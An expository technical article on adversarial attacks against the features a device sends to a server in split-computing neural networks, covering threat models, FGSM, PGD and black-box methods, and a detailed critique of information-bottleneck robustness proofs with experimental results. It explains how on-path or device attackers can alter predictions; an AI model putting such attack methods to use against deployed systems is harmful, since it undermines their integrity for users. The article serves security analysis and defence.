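# Adversarial perturbation of the features sent from device to server in split computing

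## What the device sends and how an attacker can change it

Split computing divides one neural network between two machines. A device such as a phone, camera or drone runs the first layers (the head) and sends their output to a server, which runs the remaining layers (the tail) and returns the prediction. The last layer of the head is the split point. The features are the output sent to the server, a tensor (block of values) that encodes the input. Some papers use the terms split inference or collaborative inference for split computing, and latent representations or smashed data for the features.

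An attacker who can alter the features between the device and the server can alter the prediction. A carefully chosen change, called an adversarial perturbation, can often make the server misclassify the input even though the change is small by any ordinary measure.

### Why engineers split networks, and what crosses the link

Accurate networks need more computation than small devices can supply, and wireless links are often too slow to send the raw input to a server that could run the whole network. In *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications*, Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia (2021) report that MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, two networks small enough for a phone, lose up to 6.4% in accuracy compared with the large ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also report that LoRa, a low-power radio technology common among sensors,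 carries at most 37.5 kilobits per second, so the average ImageNet photograph (44.77 KB as a JPEG file) would take nearly ten seconds to send.

Cutting an existing network in two does not help much by itself. Neurosurgeon, the first system to search for the best split point, mostly chose the input or the output layer, which means not splitting at all. The early layers of many networks produce more numbers than they take in, so an early split sends more data than the image would. A late split sends less but leaves most of the work on the device. *Supervised Compression for Resource-Constrained Edge Computing Systems* (2021) reports that such a split puts about 92% of ResNet-50's parameters there. Designers therefore insert a bottleneck, a narrow layer near the start of the network, and retrain the network so that the layer's few outputs still carry what the server's part needs.

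Matsubara, Callegaro and colleagues (2022) built such a version of ResNet-152 in *BottleFit*. The device resizes a photograph to 224 × 224 pixels in three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers. The head is a short run of convolution layers ending in a bottleneck with 12 channels of 28 × 28 values, or 9,408 numbers. At 32 bits each, these would fill 37.6 KB, not much less than the JPEG, so the device quantises them. It rounds each value to one of 256 levels, stores it as an 8-bit integer, and adds one 32-bit number from which the server can restore the original scale. The payload is 9.4 KB, which takes two seconds to send over LoRa. At the server, the first layers of the tail expand the 12 channels to the 256 that the rest of ResNet-152 expects. The remaining layers compute a score for each class, and the server sends the class with the highest score back to the device. This quantisation did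 not reduce accuracy in the tests. With transmission rates from recorded LTE traces, the split networks had 45–70% less end-to-end delay than sending the image to the server for processing.

Transformers, a newer family of networks, can produce much larger features. In *Adaptive Swin Transformer Partitioning over AI-RAN Networks*, Nguyen, Pua and colleagues (2026) split an unmodified Swin Transformer over a 5G test network. A 1.312 MB image became 34–45 MB of features, which 8-bit quantisation and lossless compression reduced to 5–6 MB. Sending the raw image to the server was still much the fastest option, averaging 328 ms per frame, compared with 1,263 ms for the earliest split under light interference and 3,843 ms for running everything on the device. It also used the least energy on the device. The advantage of splitting was privacy, because the video never left the device.

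In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) divided a small vision-language model between a drone's computer and a cloud server. A square photograph became 626,688 feature values (17 × 64 × 576). With this split, computation took 2.09 s in total, compared with 2.76 s entirely on board and 0.72 s entirely in the cloud. An attacker can adjust each value in a tensor separately, which means about nine thousand adjustable values in the BottleFit example and several million in the Swin Transformer.

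### What counts as an attack

Write $x$ for the input, $g$ for the head, $h = g(x)$ for the features and $f$ for the tail, which gives each class $k$ a score $f_k(h)$. Let $y$ be the right class, and suppose that the undisturbed system finds it. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, define an attack on the features as a perturbation $\delta$ for which

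$$\arg\max_k f_k(g(x)+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon .$$

The attack succeeds if the output is any wrong class. (In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker wants one particular wrong class.) The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$. Under the $l_\infty$ norm, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may move every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. Under the $l_2$ norm, the size is the Euclidean length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few features or spread it over all of them. The same value of $\varepsilon$ can allow very different changes under different norms. Zhang and colleagues state their $l_2$ budgets as a mean squared change per feature, so their $\varepsilon = 0.01$ lets a typical feature move by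 0.1 under $l_2$ but by at most 0.01 under $l_\infty$.

In the older literature on adversarial examples, the attacker perturbs the input instead, looking for a $\delta$ that makes $f(g(x+\delta))$ wrong. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually rescaled to $[0, 1]$, and $x+\delta$ must stay inside it. A person may also look at the picture, so researchers keep the norm of $\delta$ small as a rough stand-in for invisibility.

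Neither restraint applies to features. Their values have no explicit limits beyond those of the number format, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and nobody looks at a tensor of 9,408 numbers. Quantisation partly restores a limit on their range, since the attacker has to send 8-bit integers. But in the BottleFit format, the payload also contains the scale factor for those integers, and changing it stretches or shrinks all the features at once.

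Zhang and colleagues defend the budget $\varepsilon$ as a worst-case measure that researchers already use in cybersecurity and wireless communication, where there is no human viewer either. The budget is useful for comparing networks, but it describes real attackers less well, because someone who can rewrite the features at will has no reason to stay within it. They could replace the whole tensor with the features of a different photograph, and the server would return the class of that photograph. A limit on $\delta$ constrains an attacker only when something enforces it, such as a check for implausible features at the server, or the attacker's radio transmitter being too weak to drown out the device's signal.

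### A toy example

Take three features, $h = (0.4, 0.5, 0.2)$, and a tail that consists of a single linear layer and decides between two classes. With weights $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ it computes the margin

$$w\cdot h = 2(0.4) - 0.5 + 0.5(0.2) = 0.4$$

and picks the right class as long as the margin is positive. Under an $l_\infty$ budget, the attacker does best to shift every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight: $\delta = (-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, -\varepsilon)$. The margin falls by $(2 + 1 + 0.5)\varepsilon = 3.5\varepsilon$, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it further. The class flips once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.4/3.5 \approx 0.114$. At $\varepsilon = 0.12$, for instance, the features become $(0.28, 0.62, 0.08)$ and the margin $-0.02$. Under an $l_2$ budget the best $\delta$ points straight against $w$. The margin then falls by $\|w\|_2\,\varepsilon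 \approx 2.29\varepsilon$, and the class flips once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.175.

The more features the device sends, the less an attacker has to change each one to alter the prediction. If there are 9,408 features, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, shifting every feature by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 0.94. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel out and the margin typically moves by only about 0.01, so a system that copes well with noise can still fail under attack.

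The value of $\varepsilon$ also means little without the scale of the features. Multiplying all three features by ten and dividing the weights by ten leaves every prediction the same, but the attacker then needs $\varepsilon$ above 1.14 instead of 0.114. Comparisons of two split points at the same $\varepsilon$, or of features with pixels, have this problem unless researchers first bring the values to a common scale.

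### How attackers find the perturbation

A real tail is not linear, so the attacker has to search. In a white-box attack they know the tail's parameters and can compute the gradient of the loss $L$, the number that training pushes down and that is large when the network is wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step that raises the loss:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h L(f(h), y)\big).$$

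In the toy example this is exactly the best $l_\infty$ perturbation, because the direction of the gradient is the same everywhere. For a deep network the gradient changes along the way, and one large step can overshoot or head off in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$h^{(i+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(h^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h L(f(h^{(i)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

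Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. For $l_\infty$, it clips each feature to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The $l_2$ version steps along the gradient rather than its sign and scales $\delta$ back to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it is longer. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM at the same budget. An attacker who perturbs the features needs the gradient through the tail only, while one who perturbs the input needs it through both head and tail.

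An attack made without access to the parameters is a black-box attack. One way to run it is to query the server and use its responses. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the score of each class. They alter the tensor slightly, check whether the score of the correct class fell, and repeat this many times to find a direction that lowers it. In a decision-based attack, they see only the winning label. Most small changes leave the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing from them. A common approach is therefore to start from a tensor that the server already misclassifies and move it towards the original features for as long as the label stays wrong.

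An attacker can also train a surrogate model to imitate the unknown one, compute gradients on the surrogate, and try the resulting perturbation on the real server. Zhang and colleagues left this approach out of their experiments, arguing that features differ from model to model, so an attacker might have to train an impractical number of surrogates. Their argument concerns the effort required, and other researchers have since tried attacks with partial knowledge.

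The usual measure of the outcome is the attack success rate. For $N$ inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_k f_k(g(x_i)+\delta_i)\neq y_i\Big\},$$

which is simply the share that comes out wrong under attack. It is not the same as the drop in accuracy. A network that is right 75% of the time and suffers an attack success rate of 40% ends up at 45%, if the inputs it got wrong anyway stay wrong.

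### Where the attacker sits

The formulas assume that an attacker can add $\delta$ to $h$. How realistic this is and how much the attacker knows depend on which part of the system they can access.

Zhang and colleagues assume a man-in-the-middle attacker who reads and rewrites traffic on an insecure network without being noticed. Unless encryption and authentication prevent it, such an on-path attacker can see the features of every request and replace them with any tensor. The tail's parameters never cross the link, so a white-box attacker must get them elsewhere, for example from a public model that the operator uses. An attacker who controls both directions could instead forge the server's reply, which is much easier. Perturbing the features therefore makes sense for an on-path attacker mainly when they cannot change the reply, or when the server itself acts on the prediction.

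Querying the model is also difficult for an attacker in this position. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, argued that a man in the middle can hardly collect repeated outputs from the model before attacking, and that the perturbation found for one input does not carry over to the next. They worked with images, but the reasoning applies equally to features. In the car-to-cloud system of *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the fastest configuration takes 61.9 ms from start to finish, including 36.3 ms for transmission, so an attacker who delays each tensor for a long search would act too late or be detected. The attacker can avoid this delay by preparing beforehand. In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*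 (2026), the attacker first records passing features, trains a generative network on them, and later uses it to turn each genuine tensor into a misleading one.

An attacker at the device's input holds an altered picture in front of the camera or feeds the device an altered file, without touching the link. This gives them no view of the traffic, but they may well have a copy of the head, since every device carries one. *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context* (Esposito, Magliano et al., 2025) assumes such an attacker, who has the head, knows nothing about the inside of the tail, and can submit altered inputs and observe the resulting labels. The limits on pixel values apply again, and the attacker can produce only features that result from an actual input. But protecting the link does nothing against them, because the genuine device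 computes and sends the misleading features.

An attacker who controls the device, whether through malware or because they own it, is more powerful still. They can read the input, the head's parameters, the features and the server's replies, and they can change the features before any encryption. They can also query the tail as a legitimate client, as often as the server allows. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, modify features on the device for a benign purpose. A small extra network adds a correction to the features, without access to the parameters of the head or tail, and raises accuracy for individual users from 88.1% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Malicious software could add a harmful term at the same place.

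An attacker who has compromised the server can read the features after decryption and, depending on the extent of the compromise, the tail's parameters. An attacker with full control of the server can set the prediction directly and has no need to perturb the features. Perturbation would still be useful to an attacker who controls only part of the server, such as the process that receives the features but not the one that runs the model.

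Most work on dishonest servers concerns a different threat, in which the server tries to reconstruct the private input from the features without changing anything. *Position Matters* (2026) and *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) both assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but analyses whatever it receives. An eavesdropper on the link can attempt the same reconstruction. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reconstruction method on only 4,096 images and their features. An ordinary classifier recognised 71.3% of the images rebuilt from the features of an early block of ResNet-50, and 36.8% of those rebuilt from the last block. Reconstruction violates confidentiality and requires only the ability to read the features, whereas the perturbations defined above violate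 integrity and require the ability to change the features, either directly or through the input. Knowing how much of a photograph someone can recover from its features is little help in estimating how far a change of $\varepsilon$ in those features would move the prediction, so the two threats need separate evidence.

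## The theoretical case that deeper and smaller features are more robust

Zhang and colleagues (first posted in 2023, fifth version 2025) argue on theoretical grounds that compressing the features or splitting the network later makes the features more robust to perturbation. Compression can reduce accuracy, however, and a later split gives the device more work. If that is right, engineers who choose a bottleneck and a split point for speed are also choosing a level of security. But both proofs measure damage as lost information instead of the size of the perturbation, which causes most of their problems.

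### Measuring what the features reveal about the label

Treat the input, its label and the features as random variables $X$, $Y$ and $T = g(X)$. The mutual information between two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(Y;T)=\sum_{y,t}p(y,t)\log\frac{p(y,t)}{p(y)\,p(t)} .$$

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. If ten digits are equally common, features that identify the digit in a picture carry $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats about the label, the maximum possible. Features that reveal only whether the digit is below five carry $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

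Each layer of a network sees only the output of the layer before it. The label, the input, the features and the prediction $\hat Y$ therefore form a Markov chain, $Y \to X \to T \to \hat Y$, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The data processing inequality follows:

$$I(Y;X)\ \ge\ I(Y;T)\ \ge\ I(Y;\hat Y).$$

Processing can lose information about the label but cannot create any, and what one layer loses no later layer can recover.

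Good features should keep what matters for the label and drop everything else. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, turns this into an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{p(t|x)}\ I(X;T)-\beta\, I(Y;T).$$

The first term favours features that keep less information about the input, the second favours features that keep more information about the label, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed judging every layer of a deep network by these two quantities. Zhang and colleagues adopt this framework, but their two main proofs need only $I(Y;T)$ and the data processing inequality, not the minimisation.

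They start from the claim that $I(Y;T)$ quantifies robustness at the split, because it is an upper limit on $I(Y;\hat Y)$, the information that reaches the prediction. This step is weak because $I(Y;\hat Y)$ can be high even when every prediction is wrong. Suppose an attack makes the server read every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, and swaps the other digits in pairs in the same way. Accuracy is zero, but the prediction still determines the label, so $I(Y;\hat Y)$ stays at its maximum of 2.30 nats. $I(Y;T)$ measures what the best possible tail could recover from the features, but an attacker only has to fool the tail that the server actually runs.

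In *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) studied when $I(Y;T)$ tracks classification error. They found a strong connection in document classification, where the system judges each document from a large sample of words and the categories are spread evenly. Their setting had no attacker, however, and a split network gets only one tensor per request.

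### The compression-robustness trade-off

The first theorem starts from another result of Shamir and colleagues, about estimating mutual information from limited data. Let $T$ be a fixed function of the input that can take $|\mathcal T|$ different values, let $|\mathcal Y|$ be the number of classes, and let $\hat I(Y;T)$ be the estimate from $n$ randomly drawn examples. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

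$$|I(Y;T)-\hat I(Y;T)|\le\frac{(3|\mathcal T|+2)\log n\,\sqrt{\log(4/\eta)}}{\sqrt{2n}}+\frac{(|\mathcal Y|+1)(|\mathcal T|+1)-4}{n}.$$

Tishby and Zaslavsky shortened the right-hand side to order $|\mathcal T||\mathcal Y|/\sqrt n$, and Zhang and colleagues use that form. (In the original, the number of classes appears only in the second term, which shrinks much faster as $n$ grows.) They then reason that a trained network's information lies somewhere within this distance of an ideal value $I^*(Y;T)$, and that an adversary, who wants it as low as possible, pushes it to the lower end:

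$$I(Y;T_{\text{adv}})=I^*(Y;T)-O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal T||\mathcal Y|}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

A narrower bottleneck reduces $|\mathcal T|$ and so reduces the loss under attack. But if it is too narrow, the features can no longer separate the classes and $I^*$ falls as well, so an intermediate width is best.

This bound on estimation error does not establish robustness to attack. Shamir and colleagues bound the error that comes from having drawn one random sample instead of another. An adversary changes the features at inference time, and the bound does not limit how much this changes the mutual information. For example, an attacker who replaces every tensor with the same constant tensor reduces $I(Y;T_{\text{adv}})$ to zero, however many examples the network was trained on.

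The formula also does not include $\varepsilon$. Read literally, it gives the same loss for a tiny perturbation as for a huge one, and no loss at all for a network with unlimited training data. The two papers also use different ideal values. Shamir and colleagues use the sample to estimate the true mutual information for the same $T$, whereas Zhang and colleagues define $I^*$ as the best that the architecture could achieve with some unknown set of parameters.

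$|\mathcal T|$ counts the distinct values that the whole tensor can take. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the dimension of the feature space, which is a vastly smaller number. The BottleFit tensor has 9,408 features of 8 bits each, so $|\mathcal T| = 2^{75{,}264}$, or about $10^{22{,}657}$. Cutting the bottleneck from 12 channels to 3 leaves about $10^{5{,}664}$, still far more than $\sqrt n$, which is roughly 1,130 for the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet.

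The bound is useless long before that point. For a single 8-bit feature, the full expression from Shamir and colleagues already allows an error of about 14 nats at 95% confidence, but a label with a thousand classes carries at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. The bound therefore cannot predict which of two bottlenecks is more robust when both lie far beyond this range. Taken literally, the formula also implies that quantising from 32 to 8 bits cuts the exponent fourfold, as much as removing nine of the twelve channels.

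Tishby and Zaslavsky suggest replacing the raw count with an effective count of about $2^{I(X;T)}$, with $I(X;T)$ in bits, since a network may use few of the values available to it. But if every training photograph produces a different tensor, the estimate of $I(X;T)$ from the sample is $\log_2 n$ bits and the effective count is $n$. The bound then has order $|\mathcal Y|\sqrt n$, which grows with more data.

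The bound above also assumes that $T$ is fixed before the sample is seen. This is false for any trained network, because the head learns its features from that same sample. Shamir and colleagues prove a second bound for this case, but it also depends on the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs.

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same difficulty. It describes a counterexample by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues in which the model overfits despite low $I(X;T)$ because the encoder has memorised the training data. The paper's theorem accounts for this by adding a term for how much information the encoder's parameters contain about the training set. The theorem also depends on mutual information directly, instead of on an exponentially larger count of values. It supports the idea that compression helps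 generalisation, meaning performance on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, but an attacker chooses inputs from a different distribution.

The trade-off may still hold in real networks. In the toy linear tail, for instance, small shifts add up across features, which is a reason to prefer fewer features regardless of sample size. But the theorem does not establish the trade-off, so evidence for an optimal width has to come from experiments.

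### Features against inputs

The second theorem compares an attacker on the link with one at the device's input. Zhang and colleagues define the distortion between input and features as the label information that the input has and the features lack:

$$I(X;Y|T)=I(X;Y)-I(Y;T).$$

The identity holds because $T$ depends on the label only through $X$. Now let an input attacker produce $X_{\text{adv}}$, which the head turns into features $T'$, and let a link attacker produce $T_{\text{adv}}$ directly. Suppose both cause the same distortion:

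$$I(X_{\text{adv}};Y)-I(Y;T')=I(X;Y)-I(Y;T_{\text{adv}}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$I(Y;T_{\text{adv}})-I(Y;T')=I(X;Y)-I(X_{\text{adv}};Y)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where the inequality is the data processing inequality for the chain $Y \to X \to X_{\text{adv}}$. So the features under direct attack keep at least as much label information as the features computed from an attacked input.

The algebra is correct, but it compares attacks that destroy different amounts of information. Suppose the clean input carries 2.3 nats about the label, the attacked input carries 2.0, and both attacks cause a distortion of 0.5. The features then carry 1.5 nats after the input attack and 1.8 after the link attack, so the input attacker has destroyed 0.8 nats in total and the link attacker only 0.5. For the input attack, distortion is measured from the attacked input, which leaves out the 0.3 nats already lost. That omission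 accounts for the features' entire advantage. If both attackers had to destroy the same total, the features would by definition carry the same information in both cases.

The advantage also disappears for the kind of attack that most concerns researchers. An adversarial photograph of a cat usually still shows a cat, and an ideal classifier could still label it correctly. In that case $I(X_{\text{adv}};Y) = I(X;Y)$, and the inequality becomes an equality. Zhang and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the perturbation leaves the true mutual information unchanged. If the same assumption is applied to perturbations of the input, the features have no guaranteed advantage over the input.

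An engineer would want to compare robustness at equal $\varepsilon$ or equal attacker effort, but the theorem does not relate either of these to equal information distortion.

The chain $Y \to X \to X_{\text{adv}}$ assumes that the perturbation depends on the label only through the input. FGSM and PGD, as usually written, use the true label $y$ in the loss. This makes no difference if the input determines the label, but it can matter when inputs are ambiguous. For example, an annotator might label a smudged digit as a 4 when it could also be a 9. An attack that pushes the image away from "4" leaves a pattern that reveals which label the annotator chose, so the attacked image can carry more information about the label than the clean one.

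Networks can learn to exploit such patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that networks trained on FGSM examples classified FGSM-perturbed images much more accurately than clean ones. This "label leaking" disappeared when the attack did not use the true label.

An attack meets the condition if it uses the network's own prediction on the clean input instead of the true label, as an on-path attacker who does not know the true label must. It also meets the condition if it is tested only on inputs that the network classifies correctly, because the prediction and the true label are then the same. Zhang and colleagues restrict their ImageNet tests in this way, so those tests meet the condition, and the relevant objection is the one about equal distortion.

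### Deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues derive the claim about depth as a corollary by repeating the proof with the output of layer $i-1$ as the input and the output of layer $i$ as the features. At equal distortion, perturbing the output of layer $i$ leaves at least as much label information in that layer's output as perturbing the output of layer $i-1$ and letting the change pass through. They conclude that earlier split points are more vulnerable, and explain that a small loss of information is amplified as it propagates.

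The data processing inequality does not imply any such amplification. It guarantees only that lost information does not come back, and it still holds if every later layer loses nothing further. The norm of a perturbation can grow from layer to layer, but mutual information does not measure that growth.

Without a budget to limit the size of the perturbation, deeper features are less robust than earlier ones. Suppose an attacker at layer $i-1$ finds a perturbation that fools the server. An attacker at layer $i$ can send the tensor that this perturbation would have produced there, and the remaining layers will respond identically. The later attacker can therefore do everything the earlier one can, and can also send tensors that no earlier perturbation could produce. The same argument applies to an attacker on the link compared with one at the camera. Depth can protect the features only if the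 budget rules out the change the later attacker needs to make, which depends on how large that change is at layer $i$.

### The check on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues tested the link between information and robustness on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network has three convolution layers and a final linear layer, and classifies 99.42% of the digits correctly. They used PGD to attack either the input or the features after the second convolution layer, raising the $l_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.10. Computing $I(Y;T)$ exactly is impractical for tensors of this size, so they used five estimators. MINE, NWJ and CPC approximate it from below, and CLUB and DoE from above.

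| | Input, ε = 0.01 | Features, ε = 0.01 | Input, ε = 0.10 | Features, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.68% | 98.89% | 1.22% | 20.58% |
| MINE (lower) | 2.01 | 2.08 | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| NWJ (lower) | 1.28 | 1.31 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| CPC (lower) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 1.51 | 1.81 |
| CLUB (upper) | 9.88 | 9.88 | 8.61 | 8.77 |
| DoE (upper) | 27.44 | 27.88 | 5.08 | 21.17 |

Accuracy and all five estimates fall as the budget grows, and they fall further when the attack is on the input. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates differ widely but consider them valid because they share a trend.

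Ten classes allow at most 2.30 nats of mutual information, so every CLUB and DoE value in the experiment is above the possible maximum. An upper bound above that maximum can still be valid, but it adds no information, so only the lower bounds are useful. CPC, the highest of these, puts the true value at $\varepsilon = 0.10$ between 1.51 and 2.30 under input attack, and between 1.81 and 2.30 under feature attack. These ranges overlap, so even if every estimate is a valid bound, the true values could be equal or in the opposite order. (If the figures were in bits, the maximum would be 3.32 and the ranges would still overlap.) The five estimators are also not five independent tests, since they are all applied to the same perturbed features.

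The shared trend is some evidence that stronger attacks make the label harder to read from the features. It is much weaker evidence that $I(Y;T)$ measures robustness, because similar estimates go with very different accuracies. When the features are attacked at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the NWJ estimate is 0.97 and accuracy is 20.58%. When the input is attacked at $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the estimate is lower, at 0.89, but accuracy is 56.39%.

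In the extreme case, the network's accuracy is 1.22%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, yet the CPC estimate is that the features still contain at least 1.51 nats of label information. If that estimate is even roughly right, the attack has left most of the information in place and made the tail map it to the wrong labels, much as in the example of the swapped digits.

The accuracy figures do not depend on an estimator, and they show that the second-layer features of this network were harder to attack than its pixels at the same nominal $\varepsilon$. Equal $\varepsilon$ may not be a fair comparison, however, because rescaling the features would change the result. The experiment also does not properly test the second theorem, because Zhang and colleagues held the norm of the perturbation equal, while the theorem requires equal information distortion.

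### Training networks to compress

If discarding information about the input makes networks robust, training them with the information bottleneck objective should make them robust too. Several researchers have tried this against attacks on the input. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) lists robustness among the method's applications, citing the variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues. A VIB network adds random noise to its features, and its training loss penalizes features that carry too much information about the input.

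Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, found that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness benefit. With pixels in $[0,1]$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can turn every image solid grey, so no classifier should beat guessing. Their VIB networks still scored above 10%, the chance level, on MNIST under FGSM, so the attack was missing perturbations that existed. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PGD with enough random restarts reduced accuracy to zero. The compression had made the gradients an unreliable guide for the attacker (gradient obfuscation) but had not removed the weaknesses.

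On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues used a stronger combination of attacks. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell to zero. Networks trained with a related objective, the conditional entropy bottleneck, varied greatly between random seeds and reached 15.8% at best. They call the results inconclusive and point out that the objective does not penalize misclassifying inputs close to the original, so it does not constrain where the network places its decision boundaries.

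They also built a toy problem with two features. The sign of the first always matches the label and takes a large change to flip. The sign of the second matches the label 90% of the time and is easy to flip. An ideal bottleneck would keep only the first feature, but the VIB classifier relied on both, and shifting the second by 1 was enough to fool it.

Later work is more favourable to the information bottleneck. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports that adding an information bottleneck term to the loss improves robustness, both with and without adversarial training (training on perturbed examples). *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still uses the principle as a training objective, though it lists the difficulty of computing mutual information as a major drawback. These gains show that the objective can be useful in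 training, but not that a narrow bottleneck trained for accuracy and transmission speed has the same effect on perturbed features.

### Sensitivity as an alternative

A different line of theory starts from the size of the perturbation. Suppose that a change $\delta$ in the features moves the tail's vector of scores by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The smallest such $L$ is the tail's Lipschitz constant. If the correct class leads every other class by a margin $m$, then no perturbation with

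$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the prediction. This guarantee contains the attacker's budget, which the information argument lacks. It also gives a clearer account of depth. The margin on a clean input is the same wherever the network is split, so only $L$ changes, and $L$ is at most the product of the largest amplifications in the remaining layers. A later split removes factors from that product. If the factors are greater than one, the guarantee improves. If they are smaller than one, it gets worse. The product is usually far too pessimistic, because it assumes that the most sensitive directions of all the layers line up.

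In this framework, smaller can mean more fragile. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few neurons or a few singular values dominate each layer. The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its input along different directions. Suppose a 100 × 100 matrix has squared singular values that add up to 1. If the singular values are all equal, each is 0.1, and the layer shrinks every perturbation to a tenth of its length. If one singular value accounts for nearly all of the total, the matrix is much easier to compress, but a perturbation along that direction keeps almost its full length, which is almost ten times what it would be in the equal case.

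Barsbey and colleagues prove bounds on how much a layer can amplify a perturbation, and these bounds rise as fewer components dominate. In their experiments, attackers found and exploited the sensitive directions, and adversarial training did not remove the problem.

Their results concern weight compressibility and input perturbations, so they do not directly contradict the claim that sending fewer features is safer, but they give a reason to doubt it as a general rule. A bottleneck with three channels leaves the attacker fewer values to change, but if the tail is very sensitive to one combination of those values, a small change may be enough.

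## Experiments that perturb the features directly

After their proofs, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on networks of realistic size. For each network, they used 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs that it classified correctly, and counted how many it misclassified under each attack. They tested three standard image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152) and a version of each with a bottleneck, marked "-fc". The original networks have five blocks of convolution layers, and in most tests the attacker perturbed the output of the third block.

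The ten attacks differ in what the attacker needs:

| Attacks | What the attacker needs | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, MIM | The tail's parameters, to compute gradients | $l_\infty$ |
| PGD | The tail's parameters, to compute gradients | $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ |
| NES, N-Attack, Square Attack | The score of every class for each altered tensor | $l_\infty$ |
| Evolutionary Attack, Sign-OPT, Triangle Attack | Only the winning class for each altered tensor | $l_2$ |

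BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MIM adds momentum to those steps. The three score-based attacks would not work against a server like BottleFit's, which returns only the top-scoring class. The paper gives no limit on the number of queries, so its black-box figures do not show how long an attack would take.

Because the $l_2$ budgets are mean squares, a typical pixel can change by about 25 of its 255 brightness steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which is easily visible. The $l_\infty$ limit at the same $\varepsilon$ is 2.5 steps. An average over all ten attacks combines results from both kinds of budget.

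### Pixels against features

On ResNet152-fc at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every attack succeeded more often on the input than on the features. The gap in success rate averaged 57.49% and reached 88% for Triangle Attack. The paper gives plain percentages, which are probably percentage points. Zhang and colleagues then ran PGD, N-Attack and Triangle Attack on all six networks at $\varepsilon = 0.003$. Attacks on the input again succeeded more often in every case, and the average gap was 58.33%.

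Square Attack, Evolutionary Attack and Triangle Attack were the least effective attacks on the features. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods search a space with fewer dimensions than the tensor, where effective perturbations are harder to find. Because this is a limitation of the search, the features may still be easy to attack by other means. Square Attack, for example, changes values in square patches, which may not suit feature maps as well as it suits photographs.

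### The effect of depth

For the test of depth they attacked VGG16 and ResNet152, without bottlenecks, at the input and after the first, third and last blocks. The success rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Network and ε | PGD: input | PGD: first block | PGD: third block | PGD: last block | Square: input | Square: first block | Square: third block | Square: last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
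| VGG16, 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| VGG16, 0.006 | 99.3 | 81.6 | 50.1 | 12.4 | 79.1 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| VGG16, 0.012 | 99.7 | 96.9 | 87.2 | 27.5 | 95.4 | 17.3 | 16.0 | 3.7 |
| VGG16, 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 | 98.8 | 22.1 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
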